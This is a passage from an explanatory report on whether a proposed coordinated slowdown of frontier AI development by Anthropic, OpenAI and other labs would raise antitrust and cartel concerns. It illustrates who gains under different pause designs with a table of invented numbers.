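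Much safety cooperation needs no antitrust exemption. In a comment to federal antitrust agencies, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, proposed asking whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude competitors or suppress innovation. Joint research on detecting deceptive models would normally do none of these, but a shared limit on the rate of progress would restrain innovation by design. Six competitors signed the White House accord in September 2026 without waiting for Congress to change antitrust law. But according to Basu's summary, the terms included continuing to advance AI, so the accord left out the slowdown, which is the part of the labs' request that raises the legal problem.

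Companies can describe a joint plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission offers similar advisory opinions. ProMarket recommended a review letter for the defensive coalition formed around Claude Mythos, to keep the coalition from becoming a front for a cartel. Requesting a letter would also make the labs put their terms in writing. The letter would not protect them from lawsuits by state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it is worth much less than an exemption.

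Antitrust experts seem to prefer that more limited protection. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most respondents rejected a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the government should regulate frontier AI directly, because the major developers had shown they wouldn't protect the public on their own. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not say how many experts responded.

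Direct regulation would also remove most of the antitrust problem. As Felstead notes, companies that obey a law requiring them to stop are not conspiring. Amodei's second essay is therefore much less exposed to the cartel charge than his first. It is still open to the charge of capture, because legislation can shield an industry from competition in ways a private cartel legally can't. The airline board Stigler described kept new carriers out for decades, and since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that lobby together for laws that would hurt their competitors.

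### Who would gain from a slowdown

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two leading labs each earn 100 from customers and spend 60 on developing their next model, for a profit of 40. A slowdown would save each lab 20. It would raise a lab's profit only if the lab lost less than 20 in revenue while the slowdown lasted.

| Who slows down | Leader's revenue | Development cost | Leader's profit | Main winners |
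|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 60 | 40 | |
| Only the two leaders | 70 | 40 | 30 | Followers, who take their customers |
| Any lab that reaches a common safety ceiling | 75 | 40 | 35 | Followers, who can catch up |
| Every lab, at its present level | 100 | 40 | 60 | The leaders |

If only the leading labs slowed down, the arrangement would work poorly as a cartel because they would lose customers. It would also give the public little protection, since the followers would soon build the same dangerous models. Requiring every lab to stop where it is would work very well as a cartel, because the leaders would keep their customers, spend less and no longer fear being overtaken. The accusation is hard to dismiss because this kind of halt might also be an effective safety measure.

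Under a common ceiling, no lab could build models above a set limit, but followers could catch up and compete on price. A company that wanted safety should be willing to accept this, while one that wanted protection from competition would prefer to freeze every lab in place. The effect on competition also depends on how long the slowdown lasts and which labs it binds. If a follower is six months behind, a 90-day wait that binds only the leaders could shrink the gap to three months, while one that binds everyone would leave it at six.

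Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". A critic could read this as describing the last row, but Amodei may have meant only that a careful lab shouldn't lose to a careless one.

Chinese labs and open-weight developers would be the hardest to bring into a cartel. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already beaten the best American models at one kind of coding, and no agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would bind Moonshot. A slowdown by American labs alone would therefore resemble the second row more than the last, unless something else slowed the other developers. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, and Willison also quotes his call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the practice of training a model on a competitor's outputs.

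Both measures would make it harder for followers to catch up while the leaders slowed down. They have a national security rationale, and Anthropic supported chip controls well before it proposed a slowdown. Still, the measures are more relevant than the slowdown itself to whether the labs would be forming a cartel, because a cartel needs a way to restrain outsiders.

### Training, release or sales

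An agreement to sell less of an existing model would raise prices immediately and usually do little for safety, since the model would already be in use. If the labs agreed to delay releases, they would keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but they could still use it internally to build stronger ones. Delaying training would address that danger and would harm customers later, when better models arrived late.

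Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would restrict only a lab's use of its own new model to build the next one. The lab could presumably sell the model in the meantime, so the wait would be a poor way to raise prices. It could still slow innovation, one of the harms on the Mercatus list.

Investors didn't seem to think the policy would hurt Anthropic. Parekh reported that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. The rise is weak evidence of a cartel, because investors who expected one should also have bid up shares in the other labs' owners, and one morning's trading has many possible causes.

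### Terms that would make collusion harder

The Anthropic Institute acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. These terms also guard against collusion, since companies that can extend a pause whenever they like can use it to protect their profits. The three-step outline in the September essay sets neither a trigger nor an end date. The legal wait has both, because it would start with each new model and end after a fixed time.

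A second safeguard is to keep competitors from learning each other's prices, release dates and training schedules. If the law set a fixed wait, labs could comply without exchanging any of this information. Outside evaluators could check the other requirements, though the same inspections would help a cartel catch members who cheated. The evaluators' independence therefore matters here too, as does their power. A statute could back them with government penalties, as bank supervisors are backed. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic's voluntary arrangement lacks such penalties.

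The most revealing term is which developers the limits cover. Anthropic's June framework exempted developers below a financial threshold. If Congress applied the same threshold to the speed limits, a small frontier lab could keep going while Anthropic and OpenAI waited, as in the unprofitable cartel in the second row. Removing the exemption would make the slowdown safer but also move it closer to the last row, where the leaders gain most.
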